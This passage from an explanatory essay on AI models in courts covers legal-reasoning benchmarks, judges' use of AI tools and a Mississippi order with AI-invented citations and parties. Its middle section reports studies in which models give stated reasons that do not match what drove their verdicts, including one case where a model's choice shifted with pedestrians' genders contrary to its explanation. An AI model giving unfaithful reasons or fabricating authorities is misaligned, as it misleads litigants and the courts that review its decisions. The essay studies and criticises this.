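Mansi and Riedl recommend that lawyers and developers design laws and systems together, using prototypes and diagrams that both professions understand. They expect two difficulties. Lawyers may fixate on details of a prototype's interface, because law schools train them to spot legal problems in the details of a case. The two professions also use some words differently. Some legal scholars reserve "interpretable" for models that are understandable in themselves, while some computer scientists use it for explanations added afterwards. The workshop paper doesn't test these methods.

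It also cites a study in which lawyers expected an explanation tool to support its conclusions with citations and relevant facts. Mansi and Riedl considered this expectation mistaken because many high-performing systems couldn't provide them. Language models now produce citations and facts on request, so the problem has become whether these influenced the decision.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

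The 2023 preprint's claim that models came "nowhere close" to having the abilities a judge needs is out of date for legal analysis. The best model now scores nearly 89 percent on LegalBench, a broad test of legal reasoning, according to Lawfare. In a blinded study, contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of their peers in about 75 percent of comparisons. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found in five experiments that some models respond to both the wording and the purpose of a rule, much as people do.

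Models still decide cases differently from human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes another experiment, on which state's law applied to a case. The models were completely consistent and made no mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or law wrong.

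Whether this makes models better judges depends on what people want from a judge. A tenant whose landlord follows the rules precisely may prefer a judge who can be moved by her situation, but the landlord may not. Models also have biases. The 2026 study of cognitive biases found that they were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the whole judgement, but more prone to see victims as virtuous.

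Predicting real courts also remains difficult. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four leading 2025 models forecast every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy about individual justices reflected the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds.

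The evidence on stated reasons is mixed. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models' verdicts depend on the legal authority they name. In one illustration, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. The researchers would ask a model whether this violates the right to privacy, and then whether the same facts violate the ban on torture. A model that applies the article it names should usually change its verdict.

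The seven models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 percent of their answers when instructed to name one. But when the researchers swapped the legal question in human rights and Supreme Court cases, the models' verdicts changed only 30 to 77 percent of the time. An unchanged verdict can be correct because the facts may violate both articles or neither, so these figures don't directly measure how often the reasons were false.

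In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and at most 22 percent of answers changed. The surrounding text was still there, and a good lawyer might also have given the same answer, so this is less worrying than it sounds. Litigants should perhaps worry more that rewording the question, with the facts and the article unchanged, altered 14 to 23 percent of verdicts on one set of human rights cases. These were fairly small open models, so the best current ones may do better.

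*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its choices help other models predict what it would do in a changed situation. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were badly misleading. In one example, a model changed its choice about whether to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, contrary to the explanation it had given.

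Posner acknowledges that human judges don't always give their real reasons either. An appeal court examines whether the stated reasons support the decision, not what actually moved the judge. A tenant can therefore challenge a model's written reasons even if they don't reflect how the model reached its decision. *Explainable NLLP*, by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, distinguishes a legal explanation from a model explanation, though few of the 40 papers it reviews consider the ethics of explaining legal models.

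When a model's stated reasons are unfaithful, a successful appeal may not prevent the same error in later cases. For example, the deposit model might write that a tenant failed to prove payment, and the appeal court might find this reason wrong. If the model actually rejected the claim because there was no written agreement, correcting the rule on proof of payment won't help the next tenant. The model may reject her claim too and give another plausible reason. A verdict computed from visible arguments, as in the Imperial group's claim checker, would make the cause easier to find. Posner prefers a human judge even for cases that could go either way, "so we can argue about it".

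### What courts do now

Judges already use language models, mostly as assistants. In a survey of US federal judges, 22.4 percent used AI tools weekly or daily, and legal research was the most common purpose, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Althouse (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that over 60 percent of surveyed judges had used AI, and points out that this counts only those who admitted it. One Texas judge uses AI to prepare chronologies that would take his clerks up to an hour. Some courts elsewhere have adopted the first automated adjudicators, according to Datzov's *AI Jurisprudence* (2024).

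In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate issued an order, written with the help of AI, that temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The order listed 11 people and organisations who were not parties to the case, attributed phrases to the law that it didn't contain, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Wingate later explained that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft, which reached the public docket by mistake.

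The state pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, which still cited a case that doesn't exist, and refused to put the original back on the record. He then issued a longer-lasting injunction. On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court set the injunction aside because of "extraordinarily grave errors", which included misreadings of real precedents, and gave the case to another judge.

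During the appeal, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that the invented citations hadn't swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. In Loomis's case, the court had accepted the sentencing judge's assurance that the score made no difference.

The Mississippi appeal succeeded partly because anyone can check whether a case exists without knowing how Perplexity works. The challenger, a state government, also had its own lawyers, who had attached a copy of the original order to a later motion. Even so, the challenge took 15 months. The teachers' union and the others who had won the injunction lost it, although the appeals court did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

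Quebec's courts jointly adopted stricter guidelines after a newspaper reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision cited invented cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) summarises them. Judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. If a judge broke these rules but every citation was real, the losing side would probably never find out.
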